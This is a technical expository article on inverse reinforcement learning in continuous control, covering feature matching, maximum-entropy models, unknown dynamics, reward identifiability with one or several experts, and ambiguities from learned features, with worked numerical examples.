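# Inferring Rewards from Behaviour in Continuous Control with Unknown Dynamics and Learned Features

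## Inferring a reward from behaviour: the basic setting

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies a reward function, which assigns a number to what an agent does at each moment, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that maximises the total reward. IRL instead starts from a record of behaviour, usually an expert's, and looks for a reward function that would explain it.

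Researchers study this problem largely because rewards are hard to write, and demonstrating the behaviour is easier. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wrote that they could drive competently but could not confidently specify a reward for driving well, because a driver constantly trades off following distance, speed, pedestrians, the kerb and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. Economists came to the same problem separately, by trying to infer the preferences behind workers' choices between job offers or physicians' choices between treatments. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that the economists' standard model and the one most common in machine learning are the same model once their units agree.

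### Copying actions or inferring a reward

Behaviour cloning is a simpler way to use demonstrations. It fits a function from situations to actions by supervised learning, with the expert's recorded choices as the labels. This often works, but small errors can carry the learner into situations the expert seldom or never met. The cloned function is unreliable there, so it makes further errors, which accumulate.

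*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a robot that has to cross a city quickly. Copying the expert's turns doesn't help at an intersection the expert never visited, but a preference for roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs still applies there. Similarly, the expert's policy may not suit a learner with different limbs or motors, though the same goal can still apply.

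People also infer rewards to study the rewards themselves. For example, a health economist studying how physicians weigh risk against benefit has little use for a machine that only copies their prescriptions.

Both purposes require the reward itself, or something close to it. A method can reproduce the demonstrations faithfully with a badly wrong reward, which is no help in new conditions and misleads anyone who inspects it. Dexter, Bello and Honorio (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous State Space with Formal Guarantees*, criticised existing methods for continuous problems for mostly matching the expert's policy instead of solving for the reward directly.

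### States, policies and a linear reward

A simulated two-legged robot that runs in a vertical plane can be modelled as a Markov decision process (MDP). Its state s is a list of seventeen numbers: the height and pitch of the torso, the angles of six joints, the rates at which these eight change, and the robot's forward speed. Its action a is a list of six torques, one for each motor. The dynamics give the probability of each next state after an action in the current state, and here a physics engine supplies them. The MDP also includes a distribution over starting states, a reward r, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward t steps in the future is multiplied by γᵗ.

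A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy produces a trajectory τ, which is a sequence of states and actions. The return is the discounted sum of rewards along the trajectory. A demonstration is a trajectory that the expert produced. In IRL, the MDP's reward is not given, and the learner is given a set of demonstrations instead.

Most of the theory assumes a linear reward,

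r(s) = w·φ(s),

where φ(s) is a list of features, each a number computed from the state, and w is a list of weights. For the runner, φ might hold forward speed and effort, with a positive weight on speed and a negative one on effort. (Effort depends on the torques, so it is a feature of state and action together. Abbeel and Ng point out that this changes nothing in the mathematics.) Linearity restricts less than it seems to, since a feature may itself be any function of the state, however crooked. The burden falls on the choice of features. Abbeel and Ng took them as given. In much later work a neural network learns them.

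### Feature expectations and the matching guarantee

The feature expectations of a policy are the expected discounted sums of each feature along the trajectories it produces:

μ(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ) | π ].

Because the reward is linear, the expected return of a policy is simply w·μ(π). Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore earn the same return, whatever w may be. Abbeel and Ng turn this into a guarantee that tolerates error. Write μ_E for the expert's feature expectations, and suppose that w has length at most 1 and that μ(π) lies within a distance ε of μ_E. Then

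|return of π − return of expert| = |w·(μ(π) − μ_E)|
≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε.

These two lines don't require knowing w, and their algorithm exploits this. It finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the collection, and repeats until the margin drops below ε. They prove that the number of rounds grows only slightly faster than the number of features. They also give a worst-case bound on how many demonstrations are enough, which is about 1,750 for two features, an allowed error of a tenth of the largest possible return and 95 per cent confidence.

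Abbeel and Ng state that the procedure need not recover the expert's reward, and in general many rewards fit the same behaviour. This hardly matters for a learner that stays in the MDP of the demonstrations. But if the runner moves from a firm track to ice, an expert who knows the purpose of the running will work out a new gait, while a learner that has only matched feature expectations on the track cannot. The guarantee does not cover how well the learner's old gait will work on ice.

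Good performance can also be poor evidence that a reward is right. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) cite an example from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls. A fixed positive reward for every step until the fall is enough to produce behaviour that looks competent. This reward contains no information about hopping, yet it would pass a test based only on behaviour.

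### The Boltzmann model and its gradient

Matching leaves a choice open, since many policies and mixtures of policies can share the same feature expectations. Demonstrators also make mistakes, and a model on which the expert always acts optimally gives probability zero to a demonstration with a single slip in it. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with both difficulties by treating the demonstrator as Boltzmann-rational: better options are exponentially likelier, but none is certain. Let f(τ) be the sum of the features along a trajectory, discounted if the problem is. For deterministic dynamics the model is

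P(τ | w) = exp(w·f(τ)) / Z(w), where Z(w) = Σ exp(w·f(τ′)) over all possible trajectories τ′.

A trajectory with one unit more reward than another is about 2.7 times as likely. The principle of maximum entropy justifies this distribution. Of all distributions over trajectories that match the demonstrator's feature counts, this one has the highest entropy, so it adds the fewest assumptions beyond those counts.

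The predicted probabilities depend on whether the options are whole trajectories or single actions. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first road. Ziebart and colleagues observe that if the probability of each action depends on the value of the best route beyond it, the separate route gets 50 per cent and the other two get 25 per cent each. Under the trajectory model, each gets a third. An action-level rule gives the same answer as the trajectory model if it adds a bonus, here log 2, to the value of the shared road for the extra choice it leaves open. Gleave and Toyer show that with values computed in this "soft" way, the two models agree whenever the dynamics are deterministic.

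To learn w, one maximises the average log-probability of the demonstrations. Write f̃ for the average feature counts observed in them. Then

L(w) = w·f̃ − log Z(w).

The derivative of the first term is f̃. For the other term,

∇ log Z(w) = (1/Z(w)) Σ f(τ) exp(w·f(τ)) = Σ P(τ | w) f(τ),

which is the average feature count the model expects under the current weights. So

∇L(w) = observed feature counts − expected feature counts.

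Each update raises a feature's weight if the demonstrations contain more of that feature than the current reward predicts, and lowers it if they contain less. Learning stops when the demonstrated and predicted amounts are equal. This is the matching condition again, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee also applies here.

As an invented example of one step, suppose the runner has only three possible trajectories and the features are distance covered and effort spent. In ten demonstrations, the runner jogs eight times, sprints once and stands still once.

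| Trajectory | Distance | Effort | Share of demonstrations | Probability at w = (0, 0) | Probability after one update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0 | 0 | 10% | 33.3% | 30.6% |
| Jog | 2 | 1 | 80% | 33.3% | 38.7% |
| Sprint | 3 | 3 | 10% | 33.3% | 30.6% |

The observed counts are (1.9, 1.1). With both weights at zero, all three trajectories are equally likely, so the expected counts are (1.67, 1.33). The gradient is the observed counts minus the expected counts, (0.23, −0.23), and a step of size 1 from zero makes these the new weights. The reward now increases with distance and decreases with effort. The jog's reward is 2 × 0.23 − 0.23 = 0.23, while standing and sprinting both score zero, and the expected counts move to (1.69, 1.31), slightly closer to the observed counts. Repeated steps lead to weights of about (2.08, −2.08), at which the model gives the jog a probability of 80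 per cent.

The formula needs care when the dynamics are random. Ziebart and colleagues approximated this case by multiplying the exponential by the probability of each transition, and the same form appears in Gammelli and colleagues' textbook. Gleave and Toyer explain why this can fail. For example, an agent might choose between a safe path to a goal worth 1 and a shortcut that reaches the goal half of the time and otherwise ends in a state worth −100. The multiplied form reduces the log-weight of a successful shortcut by only log 2, so with enough discounting of delayed rewards the model predicts that the agent will take the shortcut, even though no real policy can control whether it succeeds. Maximum causal entropy corrects this by spreading probability over the agent's actions alone and leaving the transition probabilities as the dynamics set them. The gradient is still observed counts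 minus expected counts, with the expectation taken under the soft-optimal policy.

### What continuous states, unknown dynamics and learned features break

The example had three trajectories, but in real problems the number of trajectories grows exponentially with their length, so nobody can list them all, even on a finite map. Ziebart and colleagues avoided listing them by making two passes over the states. The backward pass computes each state's share of Z from the shares of its successors, and the forward pass then computes how often trajectories drawn from the model visit each state. In 2008 they ran a version of the model on more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, over a road network of more than 300,000 states. The most likely route under the learned weights shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4 per cent for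 the fastest route.

With continuous states, the sum in Z becomes an integral over all trajectories, and there is no finite table of states for the two passes to use. Discretising the states does not help, because even ten values for each of the runner's seventeen coordinates would give a table of 10¹⁷ states.

Unknown dynamics cause a separate problem. Observed counts come straight from the demonstrations, but the expected counts depend on where the policy would go, and without the dynamics nobody can calculate that. The usual answer is to run some policy, collect trajectories τᵢ, and correct for the fact that they did not come from the model. If the sampling policy produces τᵢ with density q(τᵢ), each sample gets the weight

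exp(w·f(τᵢ)) / q(τᵢ),

and the weighted average of the feature counts estimates the expected counts. The estimate is only as good as the samples. If the sampler never produces a sprint, then nothing in the update counts against a reward under which sprinting would win. *Guided Cost Learning* (2016) tackles this by improving the sampling policy on the current reward as learning goes on, so that the samples come increasingly from the regions that dominate Z. The samples can come from a physical robot. The method does rest on the simple trajectory formula, which Gleave and Toyer consider sound only for deterministic dynamics.

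The guarantee covers only rewards that are linear in φ, so learned features weaken it. If φ lacks something that the demonstrator cares about, such as keeping the torso upright, no choice of w can express the true reward. The observed and expected counts of speed and effort can still match exactly, so a match does not rule out a missing feature. Abbeel and Ng show that the resulting loss is at most proportional to the largest error in the reward at any state, but the constant grows with the horizon. At γ = 0.99, an error of e per step can reduce the return by up to 200e. When the features change during training, the reward is also not linear in everything the algorithm adjusts. Gleave and Toyer note that the maximum-entropy argument for the method then no longer holds, although the method still appears to work well in practice.

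### Equations, interaction and logged data

Authors use "unknown dynamics" for situations that differ a good deal, and what an algorithm can do depends on which of them it faces.

The easiest case is when the dynamics are available as equations or a table. The Pittsburgh road map is an example, since it shows which road each turn leads to. We can then compute expected feature counts, and the only uncertainty comes from the demonstrations.

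In the next case, nobody has the equations in usable form, but it is possible to act and observe the result, in a simulator or on a real machine. The simulated runner is an example. Dexter and colleagues assume that they can sample a next state from any state they choose. This is possible in a simulator, which a programmer can reset, but not on a physical robot in mid-stride. *Guided Cost Learning* needs only ordinary runs from the starting state.

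With live access to the environment, a learner can imitate an expert well without recovering a reward. In generative adversarial imitation learning, a classifier learns to tell the expert's states and actions from the learner's, while the learner trains to fool it, which requires fresh runs throughout training. Kang shows that the classifier's final output encodes the ratio between how often the expert and the learner visit each state and action. Once imitation is perfect, that ratio is one everywhere and the classifier returns one half for every input, so no reward can be read from it.

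In the hardest case, the learner cannot interact with the environment. It has only a fixed log of states, actions and next states, which does not show what would have followed an action the expert never took. Tossou and Dimitrakakis (2013) studied this problem in *Probabilistic inverse reinforcement learning in unknown environments*, noting that most earlier methods had relied on either a transition model or a simulator. They estimated the expert's values from the demonstrations by least squares, treated the expert's actions as Boltzmann-rational in those values, and obtained linear reward weights that performed well compared with methods that had full knowledge of the dynamics. They tested only in discrete environments, including blackjack.

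Kang describes a later, more ambitious offline method by Zeng and colleagues (2023). It fits a transition model to the log, uses that model to compute a policy for the current reward, and penalises values that depend on states and actions the log does not cover. It then adjusts the reward to make the expert's logged actions more probable. Kang judges the penalty useful, but errors in the fitted model pass into the reward, and accurate models become harder to fit as the number of dimensions grows. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) infers a distribution of rewards from logged data, where most methods infer a single value, and reports state-of-the-art performance on high-dimensional robotic control.

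Performance, again, measures behaviour, not recovery of the reward. Kang's assessment from June 2026 is that none of the modern methods in the survey recovers rewards in continuous, random environments without a transition model or nested optimisation and with a convergence proof that covers neural networks. The approach that Kang favours does better in theory, but it assumes that the reward of one action is already known in every state. It also assumes that the agent chooses from a finite list of actions, so it does not apply to a runner with six continuous torques.

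## When different rewards explain the same behaviour

Even complete knowledge of an expert's policy does not determine the reward. If the expert always takes the best action, a reward that is equal everywhere fits its behaviour, because it makes every action optimal. A reward of 1 for the expert's action in each state and 0 for any other action also fits, whatever the expert was trying to do. A Boltzmann-rational expert reveals more, because how often it chooses each action shows how much better that action is than the alternatives. We can then write down the full set of rewards that fit, but the set is still infinite.

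### A reward for every function of the state

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, consider an expert who maximises discounted reward plus a bonus of λ times the entropy of each choice. (Entropy is higher the more evenly a policy spreads its probability.) This produces the soft-optimal policy of maximum causal entropy, with λ controlling how random it is:

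π(a|s) = exp( (Q(s,a) − V(s)) / λ ).

Here V(s) is the value of a state, meaning the expected discounted total of rewards and bonuses from there on. Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)] is the value of taking action a first, and V(s) = λ log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/λ). Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) − γE[V(s′)] + V(s).

We know the policy and the dynamics, but not V. Cao and colleagues prove that for any function v of the state, exactly one reward has v as its value function and π as its policy. The formula gives this reward when v replaces V. With this reward, the future terms in Q cancel, leaving Q(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s). Because the probabilities in each state sum to one, λ log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/λ) equals v(s). So v satisfies the equation that defines the value function, which has only one solution when γ is below 1.

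Counting unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers, but the policy provides only n(k − 1) independent ones, because the probabilities in each state sum to 1. The n missing numbers are the values v(s).

Suppose a robot can be in room A or room B. It has two actions, "stay" and "switch", which always work, and it chooses each half of the time. Let λ = 1 and γ = 0.5. If v is zero in both rooms, the reward is log 0.5 = −0.693 for every action in either room. If v is 1 in room A and 0 in room B, the reward varies. For example, the reward for switching in room A becomes −0.693 − 0.5 × 0 + 1 = 0.307.

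| Room and action | Probability | Flat reward, v = (0, 0) | Uneven reward, v = (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 50% | −0.693 | −0.193 |
| A, switch | 50% | −0.693 | 0.307 |
| B, stay | 50% | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| B, switch | 50% | −0.693 | −1.193 |

Under the uneven reward, switching in A gives 0.5 more reward than staying. But it takes the robot to B, whose value is lower by 1, and at γ = 0.5 this reduces the return by 0.5. In B, switching gives 0.5 less reward than staying, but the higher value of A makes up the difference. Switching and staying therefore have equal value in each room, so the policy is uniform under both rewards.

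The two rewards differ by v(s) − γE[v(s′)]. Over a trajectory these differences cancel, because each step subtracts a term that the next step adds back. This leaves only v(s₀), the value of the starting state, which no action can change. Ng, Harada and Russell described this kind of change in 1999 as potential-based shaping. Kang credits the economists Magnac and Thesmar with proving in 2002 that it is essentially the only ambiguity in the economists' version of the model.

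The ambiguity matters once the dynamics change. Suppose the door between the rooms jams, so that both actions leave the robot where it is. The future is now the same after either action, so only immediate rewards affect the choice. Under the flat reward, the robot still chooses each action with equal probability. Under the uneven reward, it chooses "switch" in A with probability e^0.5/(1 + e^0.5), or 62 per cent, and "stay" in B with the same probability. Even unlimited data from before the jam could not have shown which of these would happen.

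Part of the trouble comes from writing the reward as a function of state and action alone. If we keep v(s) − γv(s′) as a function of the actual next state, the terms cancel under any dynamics, including those with the jammed door. The formula for r(s,a) replaces v(s′) with its expectation under the old dynamics, so the terms no longer cancel under the new ones. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) also allow the reward to depend on the next state, and they find structure in the ambiguity that can't be seen from r(s,a) alone.

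Cao and colleagues also ran a numerical test with ten states, five actions and a discount factor of 0.95, giving the learner the exact policy and dynamics. From six random starting points, the fitted reward was wrong even though it reproduced the policy with errors in the probabilities of around one in ten thousand.

Setting v = 0 gives r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s), which only restates the policy as a reward. A learner that returned this reward would reproduce the behaviour exactly but would have inferred nothing beyond it. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that fitting rewards of this form with the usual maximum-entropy objective is equivalent to behaviour cloning by maximum likelihood. Cao and colleagues make a related criticism of the trajectory formula that multiplies in the transition probabilities. When dynamics are random, using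 that formula amounts to assuming that v is constant, and hence that the expert ignores the future.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

One way to pin v down is to assume that the reward depends on the state alone. In the example, staying and switching must then pay the same in each room. In room A this means

−0.693 − 0.5v(A) + v(A) = −0.693 − 0.5v(B) + v(A),

so v(A) = v(B). With v constant, the reward is constant too, and the uneven reward drops out. What remains is the freedom to add the same number to the reward in every state, which changes no choice as long as the agent cannot affect when the episode ends. In Hopper, where a fall ends the episode, a constant is anything but harmless.

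The data can contradict the assumption that the reward depends only on the state. Under a state-only reward, the log-odds of switching are γ(v(B) − v(A)) in room A and γ(v(A) − v(B)) in room B, so they must be equal and opposite. No state-only reward can therefore explain a robot that switches 70 per cent of the time in both rooms, and its reward must depend at least partly on its actions.

Even when a state-only reward exists, it may not be unique. Two states are linked if the agent can reach both in one step from the same state, or if a chain of such pairs connects them. For deterministic dynamics, Cao and colleagues prove that a state-only reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when all states are linked. The result also holds for random dynamics if the actions in each state give as many linearly independent transition distributions as there are possible next states.

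The condition fails, for example, for a chess knight, which always lands on a square of the other colour, so squares are linked only to squares of their own colour. We can add any fixed amount to the reward of every white square without changing the knight's best moves, because its choice of moves can't affect when it stands on white.

Fu, Luo and Levine used the state-only assumption in adversarial IRL (2018). Their method gives the classifier of generative adversarial imitation learning a restricted form. The classifier computes a score

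f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

and outputs exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s)), where π is the learner's current policy. When imitation is perfect, the output is one half, which requires exp(f) = π(a|s). The score then equals the logarithm of the expert's action probability. The claim is that h absorbs the shaping term and leaves the true reward in g, up to a constant.

Kang proves the claim assuming that the true reward and g both depend only on the state, the dynamics are deterministic, all states are reachable and linked, and training reaches the exact equilibrium. If any of these conditions is not met, the proof fails and the ambiguity can return. Under random dynamics, for example, f depends on which next state occurs but log π(a|s) does not, so the required equality may be impossible. A 2024 variant by Zhan and colleagues replaces h(s′) with its expectation under a fitted model. Kang argues that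 this removes the mismatch but does not by itself make the reward identifiable.

Cao and colleagues add that Fu, Luo and Levine did not state precisely what their condition requires of the actions, and that on some readings it is too weak. A problem with only one action can have all its states linked, yet watching an agent with no choices reveals nothing about its reward. The simulated runner from the previous section violates the first of Kang's conditions if its reward includes effort, because effort depends on the torques.

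Economists more often fix v by assuming they know the reward of one action in every state. If the reward for staying is 0 in both rooms, then 0 = −0.693 + 0.5v(s), which gives v = 1.386 in both rooms and a reward of 0 for switching as well. They cannot test this assumption with the data, because any policy can be explained by some reward that is 0 for staying. If the true reward were the uneven one, which is 0.5 higher for staying in A than in B, the method would still return zero everywhere.

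### A second expert or a deadline

The jammed door exposed the difference between the two rewards by changing the dynamics. An observer can exploit this by watching two experts who share a reward but differ in their dynamics or discount factors. The formula applies to both, so for every state and action

λ log π₁(a|s) − γ₁E₁[v₁(s′)] + v₁(s) = λ log π₂(a|s) − γ₂E₂[v₂(s′)] + v₂(s).

These are linear equations in the unknown values v₁(s) and v₂(s). Cao and colleagues prove that the two policies determine the reward up to a constant if any two solutions differ only by constants added to v₁ and v₂.

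In the two-room example, suppose that an expert with γ = 0.25 also chooses evenly, and write u for its value function. The reward for staying must be the same for both experts, so 0.5v(s) = 0.75u(s) and u is two thirds of v. The reward for switching must agree too:

v(s) − 0.5v(s′) = ⅔v(s) − ⅙v(s′).

This simplifies to v(s) = v(s′), which rules out every reward except constant ones. If the true reward were not constant, an expert with a different discount factor would not have chosen evenly. With γ = 0, that expert would behave as the robot does when the door is jammed.

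Cao and colleagues repeated their ten-state test with the same reward and a second expert whose discount factor was 0.25. This time the learner recovered the reward up to a constant from all six starting points, apart from small numerical errors.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the requirement into a test that a computer can run. Write Tᵢ(a) for the matrix of transition probabilities under action a in expert i's environment, and I for the identity matrix. For each action, form the block

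[ I − γ₁T₁(a)   I − γ₂T₂(a) ]

and stack the blocks for all actions on top of each other. The result has 2|S| columns, where |S| is the number of states. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if this matrix has rank 2|S| − 1. For the two rooms with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.25, the matrix has four columns and rank 3, as required.

Dynamics without special structure seem to meet the rank condition easily. In 100 randomly generated problems with 18 states and five actions, Rolland and colleagues found the required rank of 35 (2 × 18 − 1) every time. A grid of 100 squares also met the condition when the two experts' moves went astray with different probabilities. When the experts differ only in their discount factors, the condition is the same as the one for identifying a state-only reward from a single expert, so adding a second knight with a lower discount factor would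 not help on the chessboard.

In practice, it is hard to find two experts who are certain to want the same thing, and to know both their discount factors. Rolland and colleagues suggest watching one expert whose environment changes over time. A deadline can have a similar effect. Cao and colleagues, extending a 2021 result by Kim and colleagues, show that one expert can be enough if each episode has a fixed length, the reward does not change over time, and the available actions are sufficiently varied. Near the end of an episode, the expert has less future to consider, so its choices depend more on immediate rewards. In the two-room example, the last choice before the deadline would show the 62 per cent preference directly if nothing after the deadline mattered. But this method requires many complete episodes, because the observer has to estimate a separate policy for each time step.

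### Estimated transitions

Both the formula and the rank test use the transition probabilities. If the dynamics are unknown, the observer has to estimate them, and small errors can raise the rank of a matrix. A pair of environments can then appear to pass the test even though it leaves the reward ambiguous.

Rolland and colleagues give a safer test. Let ε bound the error in every transition matrix, measured by how far the error can stretch a vector of length one. Let σ be the second-smallest singular value of the stacked matrix built from the estimates. (They write "eigenvalue", but the matrix is generally not square.) The true matrix satisfies the rank condition if

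σ > ε √(2|A|) max(γ₁, γ₂),

where |A| is the number of actions. In the two-room example the right-hand side is simply ε. With discount factors of 0.5 and 0.25, σ is about 0.23, so fairly rough estimates are good enough. With 0.5 and 0.49 it drops to about 0.009. Two experts who are nearly alike identify the reward in theory, but hardly at all in practice.

The error in the estimated matrices shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. Rolland and colleagues' bound also grows in proportion to the number of states, so the number of samples it requires for a fixed ε grows with the square of the number of states. This is manageable for a small grid, but not for a robot with a finely discretised state space.

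### Variables that no action affects

Observing more experts does not always make the reward identifiable. Suppose the next value of one part of the state, such as the weather, depends only on its present value. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is then not identifiable, even up to a constant, from any number of experts. If we add a bonus for sunshine to the reward, every policy gains the same amount, because no policy affects the weather. The colour of the knight's square is also a variable of this kind.

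They tested the result on a standard economic model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates randomly. With 20 levels each of capital and productivity, the model has 400 states, so the rank would have to be 799. For two experts who faced different amounts of fluctuation, the rank was only 552.

Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of given features, w·φ, can remove the ambiguity. The test for linear rewards adds one column to the matrix for each of the d features, along with equations that set the reward equal to this sum. Suppose the features are linearly independent. If some combination of them is constant, the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the rank is 2|S| + d − 1. If no combination is constant, a rank of 2|S| + d is enough to recover the reward exactly.

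For the firm, Rolland and colleagues used three features: output, the capital left after depreciation, and investment, with true weights of 1, 1 and −1. The rank was now 803, or 2 × 400 + 3, and the learner recovered the reward exactly. No combination of these features depends on productivity alone, which excludes the rewards that had previously made the true one impossible to identify. If productivity itself were a feature, its weight would again be impossible to determine.

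Identifiability here comes from the choice of features rather than from the behaviour. A small set of features makes the weights easier to determine but is more likely to omit something the expert cares about. A neural network that learns the features may well include some that no action affects, or some whose combinations amount to shaping terms.

### What carries over to continuous states

The results on linked states, two experts and matrix ranks are theorems about finite sets of states and actions. Cao and colleagues write that their results largely transfer to continuous problems with some technical care, and they work out one case in full. In that case, the state and the action are single numbers, the next state is a linear function of both plus Gaussian noise, and the reward is quadratic. One expert's policy leaves the reward's constant and two other numbers in it undetermined. The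 policies of two experts with different discount factors determine everything except the constant, but only because the observer already knows the reward is quadratic.

In this case, a state-only reward can explain very few behaviours. If the size of the noise is fixed, such a reward exists only if the expert's average action completely cancels the effect of the current state, so that the expert aims for the same next state wherever it starts. If an expert approaches a target gradually, its reward must also depend on its actions.

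Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove the one-expert result for general continuous states and actions, with episodes of fixed length. Two bounded rewards lead to the same distribution of trajectories if and only if they differ by a shaping term, ignoring states and actions that a soft-optimal policy visits with probability zero. The ambiguity therefore does not come from discretisation.

For linear rewards they also give a condition that does not require a table of states. The maximum-entropy loss for these rewards is J*(w) − w·μ_E, where J*(w) is the highest attainable total of reward and entropy bonus. Its matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian H(w), describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Two weight vectors w and w′ produce the same behaviour exactly when

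H(w)(w − w′) = 0,

that is, when their difference lies in the kernel of the Hessian. The kernel is the same at every w, so checking it at one weight vector is enough.

A formula for H shows what the kernel contains. Let Aₜ be the list of feature advantages at time t: for each feature, how much more of it the agent should expect after the chosen action than it would on average from that state. Then

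H(w) = (1/λ) Σₜ E[ Aₜ Aₜᵀ ],

with the expectation taken over the soft-optimal policy for w. A direction lies in the kernel if the corresponding combination of features has no advantage after any action. Sunshine is an example. So is a duplicated feature, because we can raise the weight on one copy and lower it on the other.

With deterministic dynamics and a fixed starting state, H is the covariance matrix of the trajectories' feature totals, divided by λ. The runner that stands, jogs or sprints has distance and effort totals of (0, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 3). At zero weights and λ = 1, both variances are 14/9 and the covariance is 13/9. The curvature is therefore 3 when both weights rise equally and 1/9 when one rises as much as the other falls. Neither is zero, so the behaviour determines both weights, but it determines their sum much better than their difference because more distance always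 comes with more effort in these three trajectories.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use the same matrix, H, to measure how fast the weights can be learned. They prove that the squared error, weighted by H, falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. Where the curvature is small, the weights can be far off even when the weighted error is small. In the runner example, the same weighted error allows the weights to be off by about five times as much in the flatter direction as in the steeper one. The results are purely theoretical and assume bounded features that stay fixed while the weights are learned.

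### Rescaling learned features

Learned features bring a further ambiguity, which concerns the weights and not the reward. Let M be any invertible matrix. Replace the features φ(s) with Mφ(s), and the weights w with the inverse transpose of M times w. Then

(M⁻ᵀw)·(Mφ(s)) = wᵀM⁻¹Mφ(s) = w·φ(s).

The reward is the same in every state, so we cannot tell the two versions apart from behaviour under any dynamics. Hand-written features avoid this problem because their author has fixed what each one measures. A network that learns φ could just as well learn Mφ, unless something else in its training favours φ.

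In the previous section, the runner's weights came to about 2.08 for distance and −2.08 for effort. Now replace effort with a new feature, distance minus half of effort. The same reward becomes

−2.08 × distance + 4.16 × (distance − ½ effort).

The weight on distance is now negative, although the runner wants to cover ground as much as before. A single weight on a learned feature therefore means nothing by itself. Two training runs can also produce the same reward with different weights, so a comparison should use the rewards they assign to the same states, not the weights.

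Rescaling matters for learning too, because many methods favour small weights. If we multiply a feature by ten, Abbeel and Ng's limit on the length of w allows rewards ten times as sensitive to what the feature measures. A prior on w has the same problem. Under a standard normal prior, the density at the runner's reward is about 76 times lower than at a reward of zero when the features are distance and effort, and about 50,000 times lower with the alternative features, although the reward and the demonstrations are the same. This affects any method that puts a probability distribution over the weights of learned features.

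Under the new features the Hessian becomes MHMᵀ. Whether it has a nonzero kernel does not depend on M, and neither does the error weighted by H, but the smallest curvature can take almost any size. A partial remedy is to rescale the learned features so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance over some fixed set of states. This leaves only rotations and reflections, which do not change the length of w, so a limit on the length or a normal prior has a definite meaning again. However, rotations and reflections still mix the individual weights.

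### Choosing among the rewards that fit

All these results assume that the Boltzmann model is exact and that λ is known. If λ is unknown, the overall scale of the reward cannot be determined either, since doubling both r and λ leaves the policy unchanged. Real people also depart from the model. For example, Skalse and Abate cite evidence that people discount the future hyperbolically, whereas most IRL methods assume exponential discounting. They also cite a 2018 proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that learning the model of the expert's behaviour from the same data as the reward always admits degenerate solutions if the learner chooses between joint explanations by simplicity alone.

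Skalse and Abate note that the ambiguity matters little when the reward is used for imitation, but a great deal when it is used to understand what someone wants.

Transfer to a new environment lies between these two uses, and Rolland and colleagues give an exact condition for it, which can again be checked by comparing matrix ranks. Every reward that fits two experts produces optimal behaviour in a third environment if and only if observing an expert there would not narrow down the reward any further. They tested this in a grid world where wind pushes the agent. The reward is not identifiable there because no action affects the wind. However, after four experts under different wind patterns, further experts added no information, and a policy trained on the recovered reward was optimal under a new pattern. The firm's reward also transferred to an environment with much larger fluctuations in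 productivity, even without the three features.

If the rewards that fit would lead to different behaviour in the new setting, the learner needs a rule for choosing among them. A 2025 proposal is to use a central member of the feasible set, the set of all rewards that fit. The average of feasible rewards is also feasible, because the formula for r is linear in v apart from a fixed term. But the set is unbounded, so it has no centre until someone chooses bounds. In the two-room example, letting v range from −1 to 1 in both rooms puts the flat reward at the centre. Changing the range in room A to 0 to 2 puts the uneven reward there. A central reward is a reasonable compromise when nothing else is known, but it is not evidence of what the expert wants.

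Shehab and colleagues (2025) instead narrow the set of possible rewards by making assumptions about their structure. One assumption is that the reward is sparse, meaning it seldom changes over time. Another is that it is low rank, meaning a small number of features is enough to express it. Either assumption can exclude most of the rewards that fit the behaviour, but it may also exclude the true reward if that reward changes often or depends on many features.

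## Features built from basis functions or written as code

A linear reward can use basis functions as features, such as sines, cosines and powers of the state variables, or features that a language model writes as code, instead of features from a neural network. Basis functions and code have definite formulas, so a weight means the same thing in every training run and a person can read the finished reward. Of the methods that use such features, the 2021 algorithm by Dexter and colleagues has the strongest guarantee, because it handles continuous states and unknown dynamics and has a proof of correctness.

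### Writing the dynamics as a series

Their basic problem has one state variable s, between −1 and 1, and a finite list of actions. Functions φ₁, φ₂, … on this interval are orthonormal if the integral of φᵢφⱼ is 1 when i = j and 0 otherwise. One example is the constant 1/√2 together with sin(πs), cos(πs), sin(2πs), cos(2πs) and so on. Dexter and colleagues expand both the reward and the transition density of each action in such functions:

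R(s) = Σₖ αₖ φₖ(s)
Pₐ(s′|s) = Σᵢⱼ φᵢ(s′) Zᵢⱼ φⱼ(s).

The coefficients α are the reward weights, and each action has its own infinite matrix Z. If the transitions have such a series, we can assume a linear reward without loss of generality. Whenever some reward makes the expert's policy optimal, a linear combination of the basis functions does too, because any part of the reward outside the basis averages to zero under the transitions.

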